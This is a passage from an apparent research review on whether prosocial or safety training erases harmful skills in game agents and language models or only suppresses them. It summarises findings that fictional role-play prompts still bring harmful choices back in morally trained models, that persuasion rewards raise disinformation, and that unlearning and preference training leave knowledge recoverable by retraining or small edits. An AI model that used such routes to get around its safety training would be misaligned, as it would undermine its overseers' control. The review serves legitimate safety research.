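All the games so far return to payoffs under which players may profit from defecting. Zero-sum reward is harsher, because every point the other side loses counts as a gain. In an early study, *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) trained pairs of networks to play Pong from the raw screen image. A player that missed the ball always lost 1 point, and the player that had hit it past them received ρ points. The researchers set ρ to nine values from +1, the ordinary zero-sum game, down to −1, where both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out.

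At ρ = 1, the agents hit the ball about 7 times per point, often sent it off the walls at an angle, and learned to serve quickly. At ρ = −1, they averaged about 650 hits per point, with great variation, and almost never used the walls. In some rallies both paddles moved to the upper edge of the screen and passed the ball straight back and forth. Because a new rally could only lose them points, these agents also stopped choosing to serve and waited for one of their occasional random actions to start the game.

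Tampuu and colleagues trained a separate pair of agents from scratch for each value of ρ and never switched agents from one reward to another. Their results show the behaviour each reward produces after 50 rounds of 250,000 training steps each, but we can't infer from them how fast a cooperative pair would turn competitive.

Pong would suit such an experiment well, because competitive play has parts of different difficulty. Serving takes one button press, and agents that choose 5 per cent of their actions at random would soon discover that it now leads to reward. Hitting an angled shot past an opponent requires control of the paddle, which the cooperative agents have, and practice at aiming for the walls, which they have mostly lacked. If the agents resumed serving at once but took as long as an untrained network to learn angled shots, that would show they had lost the skill of attacking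 or never acquired it. They would have kept most of that skill if both behaviours returned quickly. Tampuu and colleagues saved their networks after every round of training, so the networks needed for such a test already existed in 2015.

### Extortioners that learn to cooperate

A recent line of work starts with agents that have demonstrably learned to exploit others through extortion. An extortionate player rewards and punishes its partner so that the partner earns most by cooperating, while the extortioner keeps the larger share. This works only on a partner that adapts. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that take their partners' learning into account, and used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to explain how cooperation can arise between such agents. In their account, an agent facing a naive learner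 does best to extort it, but when two extortioners meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, reproduced these steps one at a time, in games of 100 rounds where mutual cooperation pays each player 1 per round and mutual defection pays nothing. They first trained an agent against a wide range of fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent during a game and adjust its play without any change to its weights. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it. When trained with A2C, a standard learning algorithm, the extortioner earned about 1.25 per round, more than mutual cooperation would have paid. At that rate, the game's payoffs leave the partner at most 0.5. Finally, they trained two extortioners against each other, and both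 moved towards cooperation.

These experiments did not add or remove a prosocial reward. Each agent pursued its own payoff throughout, and only its partner changed. The work is still relevant because it produces an agent that used a harmful strategy successfully and then stopped, which the other experiments in this section do not. Weis and colleagues could have tested whether such an agent would extort a naive partner again by pairing it with the frozen agent from the first step, but their results for the extortioners end with the two playing each other and do not include that test.

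A related result makes it likely that some exploitation would survive. In the main experiment, agents played half their games against each other and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without being told which was which. The agents ended up cooperating with one another. Partway through training, while this cooperation was still increasing, they often defected against opponents they had identified as fixed strategies unlikely to retaliate. The same network can evidently hold both patterns. But exploitation was still rewarded in the games against fixed strategies, so the agents had no occasion to forget it. It is harder to predict whether exploitation would survive in two former extortioners that have played only each other for a long time.

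A return match would give a clearer answer with A2C than with the main method of Weis and colleagues, a predictive model that also plans ahead. That model starts each phase of training with fresh random weights and relearns from a growing store of recorded games. Extortion could persist simply because the old games were still in the store, which would not show whether networks keep unused skills. A2C avoids this problem because it updates a single network throughout. However, some of the A2C pairs moved towards cooperation and later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed, so an experimenter would have to start the return match while the pair was still cooperating.

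### The missing experiment

The obvious next step is to take agents that learned to cooperate in Harvest or Cleanup, remove the shaping reward, and count beam hits as training continues, first on the game's own payoff and then on a zero-sum reward. A limited literature search found no such experiment, though one may well exist.

Payoffs alone can explain nearly all the results in this section. Players went back to defecting where defection had the higher payoff and kept cooperating where it didn't, which a designer could have predicted without knowing how shaping changes an agent. Testing whether the skill of attacking survives shaping, and how many updates attacks take to return, requires a game in which agents have to learn the attack.

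Coins would be an easier place to start. It would show how fast a disposition changes but little about skill, because agents use the same movements in ordinary play as they do to cause harm. A test of skill needs a harmful act that a cooperative agent has no other reason to perform, such as firing the beam in Cleanup once the agents have learned to leave each other alone.

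## Language-model agents under new rewards and new roles

Language models complicate the question in two ways. First, they learn to predict text from a large body of human writing, which includes descriptions of betrayal, extortion and fraud, before anyone trains them on a game. A designer therefore can't shape their behaviour from the start of training, as is possible with an agent in Harvest. Second, a language model receives its situation as text, called the prompt, and a different prompt can change its behaviour immediately.

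If a language model turns harmful after prosocial training, the cause may be further training on a new reward, which changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers). It may also be a new prompt, which brings out behaviour the model was already capable of without changing the weights.

### Moral rewards for a small model

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion weights, on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They gave the model the payoff table and each player's last move, and asked which action would earn the highest score. The prompt used neutral labels, "action1" for cooperating and "action2" for defecting. The partner was either a second copy of the model, learning at the same time, or tit-for-tat, a strategy that repeats the other player's last move.

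They compared four rewards. The game reward is the model's own payoff. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both payoffs, which is reward sharing with w = 0.5, doubled. The deontological reward, named after the view that morality consists in following rules, takes away 3 points when the model defects against a partner that cooperated on its previous move, and is otherwise zero. The last reward adds this penalty to the game payoff. Their definitions imply the following immediate gains from cooperating instead of defecting:

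| Reward | Gain if the partner last cooperated | Gain if the partner last defected |
|---|---|---|
| Game | −1 | −1 |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 |
| Game and deontological | +2 | −1 |

Under the game reward, the model learned to defect even against tit-for-tat, whose retaliation makes cooperation the better choice for a patient player. Training apparently reinforced each move almost entirely according to its immediate payoff. If so, the threat of retaliation would not keep the model cooperating after a moral reward stopped.

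The utilitarian model learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator, and during training it came to generally cooperate, although its reward was the same for either action after the opponent defected. The model trained with the combined reward defected about half the time but avoided defecting against cooperators. Results were similar when two models learned together, though they defected slightly more under the utilitarian and combined rewards.

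The prompt always included an instruction to get the highest score, and only the reward differed between these runs. The moral rewards therefore trained the model to respond to a selfish instruction by cooperating.

### From selfish reward to moral reward

In two further sets of runs, Tennant and colleagues trained the model on the game reward for 500 episodes, then on a deontological or utilitarian moral reward for another 500, with one learning update per episode. After the switch, the model defected less, but it did not become as cooperative as models trained on a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes.

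Tennant and colleagues attribute the gap to the shorter moral training. Saturation could also contribute, since a model that defects almost every time rarely tries cooperating. Comparing the switched models with the purely moral ones at episode 500, when both had received the same amount of moral training, would help separate these explanations.

In later tests with learning turned off, the switched models reportedly played much like the models trained only on a moral reward. The match was probably incomplete, because the paper also reports that models trained on anything other than a purely moral reward fell further short of both moral standards.

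Tennant and colleagues call this change "unlearning", by which they mean "re-prioritizing certain principles in an agent's decision-making" rather than removing knowledge from a model. Their experiment gives no reason to think that the model forgot how to defect, since defecting only requires answering with the other label. They also trained the model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so removing the added weights would restore the original model.

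Switching a model from selfish to moral reward is the reverse of withdrawing a prosocial reward. It shows that moral training can suppress a learned selfish strategy, but not how quickly the strategy would return. A third training phase, back on the game reward, would measure that. The switched models suit this test because they have a documented history of defection. If they began defecting sooner than models trained only on the moral reward, and both groups started from the same cooperation rate, the earlier selfish training would have made defection faster to learn again, which is called a relearning saving.

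That test would also need a control for the penalty that this kind of training usually applies when a model drifts too far from its original answers. Once the moral reward stops, the penalty alone pulls the model back towards its original behaviour. A run with the penalty and no reward would show how much of the return is due to this pull.

### Goals, habits and labels

A model that had learned to value the total payoff should defect in a game where defection produces the highest total. Tennant and colleagues tested models on such a game, as well as on the Stag Hunt, Chicken and a game of conflicting preferences. The models did not learn during these tests, their partner moved at random, and the actions had new labels, "action3" for cooperating and "action4" for defecting.

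The utilitarian model cooperated almost every time, even in the game where this lowered the players' combined payoff, so its cooperation counts as a habit under the devaluation test. Tennant and colleagues suggest that the model either learned a bias towards cooperation, because cooperating was always best in its training game, or could not take its partner's previous move into account.

The deontological model followed its rule in all five games. It almost never defected against a partner that had just cooperated, but it mostly defected after its partner defected. Moral training changed when the model defected, but the model still defected regularly.

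Researchers disagree about how far the lessons extend beyond the training game. When the experimenters swapped the meanings of the two original labels, the model's behaviour changed, so part of what it had learned was tied to those labels. In the new pair of labels, cooperation still had the lower number. A habit of picking the lower number could explain the utilitarian model's play, but not the deontological model's, which depended on the partner. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the long training and the similarity between the training and test games make generalisation difficult to prove.

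*Pedagogical Games*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports transfer between less similar tasks. After a model was trained with moral rewards on purely numerical games, its harmful actions in interactive environments with unrelated content fell by up to 35 per cent. This required training on repeated public goods games, in which players choose how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone, rather than on pairwise reciprocity games. The complexity of the training game also had to suit the model's ability. The Prisoner's Dilemma may therefore be a poor choice for teaching generally good behaviour. But even wide transfer under fixed weights would not make the behaviour durable if a later reward favoured harm.

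### A reward for pleasing an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what a later reward can do to a model. El and Zou trained two openly available models with about eight billion weights each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Each model wrote two messages about the same product, candidate or news story. Another language model then simulated an audience of 20 people, and the trained model learned to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. A second method also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

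The training did not directly reward falsehood, and El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful. They then used a language model to check messages about new products, candidates and stories. The table gives the percentage of messages flagged, with a range where the two training methods differed.

| Flagged content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
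| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 | 1.27–1.43 | 2.28 | 2.41–2.60 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 | 29.87–30.01 | 23.02 | 24.45–24.97 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 | 6.97–7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 | 3.97–4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53–6.64 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.69–1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24–1.37 |

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's social media disinformation had the largest relative increase, 188.6 per cent, but Llama's fell. The changes came quickly, with the simpler method needing only about 64 updates (one pass through 1,024 training items in batches of 16).

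This change of reward resembles withdrawal because developers had already trained both models to follow instructions and behave acceptably. The new reward favoured whatever the audience liked and gave no credit for honesty. El and Zou did not test versions of the models from before the developers' training. Some of the deceptive messages may reflect tendencies that the developers had suppressed, while others may be new. Training those earlier versions on the same audience would provide the comparison needed to measure a relearning saving.

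Competition may not explain all of the change. Qwen's sales pitches became hardly more persuasive, winning at most 50.5 per cent of comparisons with the original model's, yet their rate of misrepresentation rose by 40 to 57 per cent. Fine-tuning on the model's own messages might have caused some of this rise, regardless of which messages the audience preferred. Comparison with a control model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much.

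### Incentives that conflict with ethics

A prompt can change a model's behaviour by more than the audience reward did. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) tested nine models released in 2024 and 2025 without training them further. Their framework, MoralSim, sets the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game in three business stories. Depending on the story, the model runs a company that can violate its users' privacy to win customers from a rival, misreport earnings to a partner, or use a cheaper process that harms the environment. The prompts set no explicit goal.

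GPT-4o cooperated 20.1 per cent of the time without a story, and took the cooperative, ethical option 68.1 per cent of the time with one, averaged over the three stories. The same weights can therefore produce very different behaviour under similar incentives. None of the nine models behaved ethically throughout. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate with a story, at 76.3 per cent, and Qwen-3-235B-A22B had the lowest, at 7.9 per cent, up from zero without one.

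All nine models cooperated less when low earnings could end the game early. They also cooperated less in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the public goods game, where a model could contribute part of its money. Most behaved best in the story about reporting earnings to a business partner. The wording mattered much less than the situation, at least for the two models that Backmann and colleagues tested with paraphrased prompts. Paraphrasing changed those models' cooperation rates by 1.8 percentage points on average.

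A low score does not always mean that a model is ready to exploit others. In the main tests, the opponent either always cooperated or always defected, so a model that copied its opponent would score around 50 per cent if it met both equally often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55.8 per cent, and its moves matched the opponent's previous ones about three quarters of the time, so its defections may have been largely retaliation. DeepSeek-R1, in contrast, defected against every type of opponent in the environmental version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

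MoralSim cannot separate the effects of a model's moral training from those of the rest of its training, because the nine models differ in too many ways. Separating them requires copies of one model trained on different rewards and then given the same prompts.

### Hostile roles after moral training

Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained three models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, using the game payoff alone or the payoff plus one of two moral rewards. One was based on the model's actions, following Tennant and colleagues. The other was a second language model's score for the quality of the model's moral reasoning.

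Singh then presented 30 short stories, each with four possible actions, and rated the choices for harm, deception and similar faults on a scale where 0 is best. He repeated the test with five kinds of hostile role instruction in the prompt. The table shows how much the score worsened on average under these instructions.

| Model | Untrained | Game payoff only | Payoff and action reward | Payoff and reasoning reward |
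|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.027 |

The evidence is strongest for Gemma-2-27B, where the confidence intervals for the morally trained models do not overlap with those for the untrained and selfishly trained models. For Llama, the differences are too uncertain to support a conclusion. Training on the game payoff alone made little difference to Gemma-2-27B, so its protection did not come from playing the game.

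One kind of instruction, role-play as a fictional character, still worked. On Gemma-2-27B it accounted for about 60 per cent of the worsening that remained after training with the reasoning reward. On Gemma-2-9B the two morally trained versions scored 0.264 and 0.288 in this role, slightly worse than the untrained model's 0.246, although they resisted the other four kinds of instruction well. The right prompt could therefore still bring back the harmful choices without further training. This is evidence of a disposition that depends on the prompt, but choosing a harmful option from a list takes too little skill to show that the models kept the ability to carry out a complicated attack.

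In a larger experiment on Gemma-2-27B, with 205 stories and five training runs per condition, Singh tested whether the moral content of the reward mattered. A quarter of the training episodes included hostile role instructions. Scores worsened by an average of 0.175 for the untrained model and 0.030 for the model trained with the reasoning reward. A third group saw the same hostile instructions but received random rewards over the same range as the reasoning scores. Its scores worsened by 0.168, so familiarity with the instructions was not enough to protect the model.

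The action reward also reduced the worsening, to 0.045, but the reason is less clear. Gemma-2-27B cooperated more than 95 per cent of the time before training, so there was little for this reward to correct. Only 10 of 3,040 responses met the condition for a positive action reward. Singh acknowledges that some general property of rare rewards, rather than their moral content, might explain part of the effect. Training on the game payoff alone, with the same hostile instructions, would be another useful control.

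Resistance to fictional roles improved only partly in this experiment. The models almost completely resisted the unnamed fictional role they had practised with. With named characters that Singh had kept out of training, the reasoning reward lowered the scores from 0.280 to 0.167 and from 0.322 to 0.151. Both reduced scores are still more than three times the score of 0.045 without a hostile role.

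In the first experiment, moral training also lowered Gemma-2-27B's accuracy on a separate test of ethical judgement from 78.0 to 66.5 per cent. The drop came from changes in the model's answers, not from a failure to give readable ones. Some of its resistance to hostile roles might come from a broad shift in how it answers questions about right and wrong.

### What changed inside the model

Singh also compared the internal activity of the 46-layer model Gemma-2-27B before and after training. He used a similarity measure that equals 1 when two networks respond to the same inputs with the same pattern of activity. The average across layers was 0.98 after training with random rewards and between 0.82 and 0.83 after moral training. The difference in activity between hostile and ordinary prompts was largest at layer 12 in the morally trained models and at layer 20 in the others.

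Singh calculated a direction that separates ordinary from hostile prompts in the layer 21 activity of the morally trained model. Adding this direction to the untrained model's activity cut the average worsening from 0.173 to 0.054, which is 83 per cent of the improvement that moral training achieved. The same direction also separated the two kinds of prompt in the untrained model, so moral training may have built on a distinction already present in the network.

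The adjustment recovered only 29 per cent of the improvement for the fictional role. Singh then tested the effect of disabling 160 attention heads, the components through which a model combines information from different parts of a text, in the morally trained model while it played the fictional role. Disabling 25 made its choices worse, and disabling 38 made them better. After moral training, then, some heads still made the model more likely to go along with the role, while others made it less likely. This fits suppression of the harmful behaviour better than erasure, although only retraining the model could show how quickly that behaviour would spread to ordinary prompts.

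### Exploiters that trade honestly

Cooperative training can seem to withstand even a direct instruction to exploit others. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on the Red-Black Game, a Prisoner's Dilemma between two teams whose members discuss each move and then vote. They trained the model without a reward, by having it imitate cooperative arguments written by a larger model, and filtered out any arguments that relied on retaliation.

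They then placed the trained model in Sugarscape, a simulated world where 100 agents need both sugar and spice to survive. Most have to trade, and an agent can agree to a deal and then fail to deliver. One population used the trained model and another used the original, with identical instructions to behave as exploiters. With the trained model, 91.5 per cent of encounters led to a completed trade and 85 per cent of agents survived, compared with 21.6 per cent and 13 per cent with the original.

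Hsing and colleagues interpret this as a cooperative disposition that persists under adversarial instructions. But an exploiter in Sugarscape also needs to trade, because an agent that runs out of either resource dies. The trained agents held three times as much wealth at death as the untrained ones, so they may simply have pursued their own interests more competently. Their self-descriptions hardly changed, rising by an average of 0.046 from −0.8 on a scale from −1 (pure self-interest) to 1 (pure altruism).

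The trained agents also interacted only with each other. A stricter test would place one of them, under the same instructions, among partners that always honour their deals, and count how often it cheats them. Completing a trade would then no longer always be in the exploiter's interest, so cooperation would be better evidence of a cooperative disposition that the prompt had failed to override.

### When the cooperative partners leave

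Hsing and colleagues also removed a source of cooperation without changing any weights. In the Red-Black Game, teams of five unmodified Qwen agents cooperated in 24.8 per cent of rounds. Replacing one agent with the trained model raised the rate to 62.2 per cent, mainly through the model's arguments. When the trained model could only announce its vote, cooperation dropped to 38 per cent.

Once teams had reached stable, high cooperation, the researchers replaced the trained members with unmodified ones:

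| Trained members removed | Cooperation before | Cooperation after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 82.5% |

Cooperation declined but stayed far above 24.8 per cent. This looks like hysteresis, although the remaining agents' weights had not changed. The game deletes each round's discussion but passes on its outcome, so the new teams could still see that cooperation had just succeeded. Hsing and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a lasting norm from the effect of this record, and suggest that starting a new game would be a better test.

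The selection of teams may also have exaggerated the effect. Teams with one trained member cooperated in 92.6 per cent of rounds before the removal, compared with the usual 62.2 per cent, so they may have been unusually cooperative. After the removal, cooperation continued almost unchanged in scenarios about a pandemic and AI safety, but fell more steeply in an election scenario and in a version that gave only the payoffs.

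Harmful influence spreads through the same channel. Hsing and colleagues trained another agent to argue for defection and placed it among unmodified Llama-3.1-8B agents, whose cooperation rate fell from 62 to 13 per cent. An experimenter who withdraws a prosocial reward from a group of language models could easily mistake this influence for a change in every model. Testing each model separately after the withdrawal, with a fixed prompt and no record of earlier rounds, would show which had changed.

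## Evidence from inside networks on whether skills are erased

An agent that behaves well in every test may still have a harmful skill it doesn't use. Researchers can look for one either by comparing the network's weights and internal activity before and after training, or by retraining the network and measuring how much training it takes to bring the old behaviour back. Nearly all of this work uses language models, and most of it concerns knowledge or writing style rather than strategy.

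### A thin change over an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, chose tasks so simple that they knew what the network had to compute. They trained a small language model to count how often a given letter, almost always *a*, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) to count *b* instead. In some versions, every fine-tuning string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could keep counting *a* and add one.

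After fine-tuning, the model no longer gave correct counts of *a*. But when fine-tuning used a small learning rate, disabling just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old skill and damaged the new one. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity, could still recover the number of *a*s. Jain and colleagues call the added part a wrapper, meaning a thin change that leaves the old skill in place. Fine-tuning with a larger learning rate changed the model more, and the probe became less accurate in models that had rarely counted *b* before fine-tuning.

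Retraining gave a less dramatic result. These models took about 3,000 steps to count *a* perfectly again, about a third fewer than the 4,500 or more taken by a comparison model that had originally learned to count *b*. Models that had often practised both letters before fine-tuning recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps.

In a more realistic test, Jain and colleagues trained models to write short stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. A control model's original training included no twists. Finally, they trained all the models to write twists and used a classifier to measure the percentage of stories that had one. The table gives some of the results. For the fine-tuned models, these come from the larger of two learning rates.

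| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on stories without twists | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| The same, with added randomisation | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw a twist | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The randomised model and the control both started at 12 per cent, so a difference in starting behaviour can't explain why the randomised model was ahead after 30 steps. But the sample was apparently tiny. Almost every percentage is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests about 16 stories per figure, and 56 against 31 per cent would then be nine stories against five. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the stories, is firmer evidence. The fine-tuned models' loss dropped within 30 to 300 steps to a level the controls never reached.

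### Toxic features that stayed in place

A wrapper in a few neurons is easy to find, but training can also suppress a behaviour through many small changes. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied abusive language in GPT2-medium, an older model with 24 layers. They trained a probe to recognise toxicity using more than half a million online comments, then searched for sets of weights that pushed the model's activity in the direction the probe had learned. When active, these weights made abusive words more likely. Subtracting the contribution of one set lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, so the weights helped cause the abuse.

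Lee and colleagues then used preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of texts to favour one over the other. This reduced toxicity to 0.208 but left the toxic weights almost unchanged. Tiny changes across many layers had shifted the model's internal activity so that it no longer triggered those weights. A small direct edit to the weights then returned toxicity to 0.458. The edit involved no training, so fast learning can't explain the return.

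Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes were so small and widespread because preference training, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalizes the model for departing from its original version. Training a language model with moral rewards often includes a similar penalty, so a search for a few neurons that suppress the harmful skill might find none, even if the skill is intact.

### Hidden facts and removed facts

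Unlearning methods are supposed to delete selected knowledge from a trained model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of success. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the model's weights and U the unlearning method. The method has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In other words, the weights after unlearning should provide no help in guessing the answer.

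Nobody can directly calculate how much unlearned information remains in a large model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with unrelated facts. They make the model unlearn a set of facts, retrain it on some of them, and test it on the others. Learning the year of one event does not teach a model the year of another, so any answers the model recovers must have stayed in the weights.

All three methods mostly hid facts from the models' original training rather than erasing them. Retraining brought accuracy back to at least 88 per cent of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. In one test, harsher unlearning cut accuracy to 25 per cent on material the model was supposed to keep, and the "forgotten" facts still came back. An agent can therefore become much worse at other tasks without losing the skill that training was meant to remove.

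The results differed for invented birthdays that the model had learned in a short extra phase of training. With two of the three methods, recovery was below 35 per cent, so the retrained models must have answered fewer than 35 per cent of the questions correctly. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2 per cent at best, so the two methods may have removed these facts. In a separate check, Deeb and Roger hid birthdays in layers that unlearning could not change. Retraining then raised accuracy from 35 to 83 per cent, which shows that their test can detect hidden birthdays.

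This result comes from a single dataset, but it suggests that how long a network has had a skill affects how well the skill survives later training. An agent that learned to attack just before prosocial shaping might lose the skill more completely than one that had attacked since the start of training.

Some newer unlearning methods intervene only while a model is running and do not change its weights. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of thirteen unlearning methods, such runtime methods may suppress the model's outputs but leave the underlying representation intact.

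### Knowledge kept out from the start

Developers can also try to keep a model from ever learning something. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, after removing documents on biology that could be misused. Their stricter filter discarded 8 to 9 per cent of all documents, and the models showed no apparent loss of ability in other subjects. To measure what the models knew about the removed topics, they used harmless questions as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge.

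The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues report that other researchers could undo earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, within several hundred steps or fewer. Retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia articles unrelated to the suppressed knowledge defeated one of the best of these safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

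The encyclopaedia articles could not have taught the safeguarded models what came back, so the models must already have contained it. An equivalent test for a shaped agent would be to retrain it on a harmless task, such as collecting apples alone, and then see whether it attacks. If it attacked again without any reward for attacking, and an agent that had never learned to attack did not start after the same retraining, shaping had probably only suppressed the skill.

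Filtering prevented the models from storing the knowledge, but they could still answer well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Similarly, a game agent that had never learned to attack might do so immediately if it could follow another agent's example.

### How much reinforcement learning overwrites

Prosocial shaping uses reinforcement learning, whereas most of the studies described so far trained their models on chosen texts. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates supplied answers instead of trying its own. They trained a language model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. At the same performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability.

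Forgetting depended mainly on how far the model's behaviour had moved on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

where π₀(y) and π(y) are the probabilities of output y before and after training. This distance accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71 per cent in the language models. Reinforcement learning keeps the distance small because it can only strengthen outputs that the model already produces sometimes, even without a penalty for drifting. When Shenfeld and colleagues gave the small network supervised examples that kept the distance as short as possible, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

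If this rule holds in Harvest, an agent whose reward discourages beam hits should make the smallest change that avoids them. It would stop firing but keep the ability to find a rival and aim. However, the divergence from its earlier behaviour keeps growing as firing becomes rarer. For an agent that used to fire 90 per cent of the time in some situation, the divergence is 1.76 once firing has dropped to 10 per cent and 5.89 once it has dropped to 0.1 per cent. A long shaping phase could therefore erase more than a short one. These numbers can't be converted into an amount of lost skill, because the relationship between divergence and forgetting varies by task.

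The study also found that, in the image network, changes in the weights accounted for only 34 to 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting, and changes in internal activity for only 52 to 55 per cent. Nearly unchanged weights, like those Lee and colleagues found, are therefore weak evidence that a skill has survived, much weaker than the return of toxicity after a small edit.

Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger change in behaviour causes more forgetting. They also did not study algorithms that learn during play from stored records of earlier actions. Deep Q-learning, a common choice for game agents, is one of these.

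### The pull of earlier training

Language models may also drift back towards their original training. Ji, Wang and colleagues call this tendency elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). In their theoretical model, further training disturbs a network's fit to each earlier dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. A model's original training text is far larger than the set of examples later used to teach it good behaviour, so further training should weaken the good behaviour first.

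Ji and colleagues trained two models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe conversation, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models given more positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline slowed as they approached their original behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models that had more training before the experiment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual examples, proposing that those furthest from the model's current predictions contribute most to the drift.

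In the toy model of return times, by contrast, longer shaping made the return slower. Part of the discrepancy comes from how the models learn. Ji and colleagues supplied examples of bad behaviour to imitate, while the toy agent learns from reward. Suppose we instead train the toy agent to imitate defection. Each step then changes θ by −hp, where p is the probability of cooperating and h the step size, and the return to 50 per cent cooperation takes

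$$n \approx \frac{1}{h}\int_0^{\theta_0}\left(1+e^{-\theta}\right)d\theta=\frac{\theta_0+1-e^{-\theta_0}}{h}$$

| Cooperation at the start | Steps when learning from reward | Steps when imitating defection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,080 | 56 |
| 0.999 | 10,130 | 79 |

Imitation almost eliminates the delay caused by a very low probability of defecting. All the retraining tests in this section used supplied examples, so they are good tests of whether a skill remains, but they can greatly underestimate how long an agent learning from its own rewards would take to start using it again.

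Imitation does not fully explain the results of Ji and colleagues, whose better-behaved models became worse than the others. A more cooperative toy agent takes slightly longer to return to selfish behaviour, even when it imitates. If the cause is a pull towards earlier training, an agent with a long selfish phase and a short prosocial one should revert quickly, while an agent shaped from its first step has no earlier behaviour to return to. Varying the length of the selfish phase while keeping the shaping the same could test this.

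### From language models to game agents

A limited search found no studies that inspected socially rewarded game agents both before and after their training changed. The doctoral thesis *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes the interpretation of multi-agent systems as under-studied, partly because interactions between agents make it more difficult.

*Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo, 2023) reports that when self-interested agents were trained to build internal models of their surroundings, those models held information about other agents' actions. In Harvest, an agent might use such information only to decide which apples to pick, so a probe that found information about a rival in a shaped agent's network would not show that the agent could still attack that rival. The story experiment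 has the same limitation, because its probe measured whether a model could recognise a twist, which is necessary but not sufficient for writing one.

One objection to applying the language-model results to game agents is that strategies, unlike isolated facts, rely on skills used in ordinary play. An agent that never fires its beam still moves, turns and watches its neighbours, which preserves most of the skills an attack requires. Complete erasure is therefore less likely than it is for an isolated fact, but retained skill is also harder to prove, because practising one attack helps with others. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that, for this reason, their method does not cover abilities such as programming.

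Another objection is that small networks have less spare capacity, so new learning is more likely to overwrite old skills. Experiments by Leibo and colleagues in 2017 give this some support. In their game Gathering, agents collect apples and can aim a beam at each other. Defection required a larger network than cooperation because hitting an opponent is harder than picking apples. But since picking apples is easy, an agent that switches to doing so peacefully has little new to learn and little need to reuse the neurons it used for aiming. Overwriting seems more likely in Cleanup, where shaping also has to teach an agent when to leave the orchard and clean.

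Evidence on how network size affects whether old skills survive is mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues saw reinforcement learning preserve old abilities in an image network with only three layers. But Ji and colleagues found that smaller models had a weaker tendency to return to earlier behaviour, so a small game agent may revert less readily than a large language model. Repeating one shaping experiment with networks of several sizes would show which effect matters more.

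### What fast relearning proves

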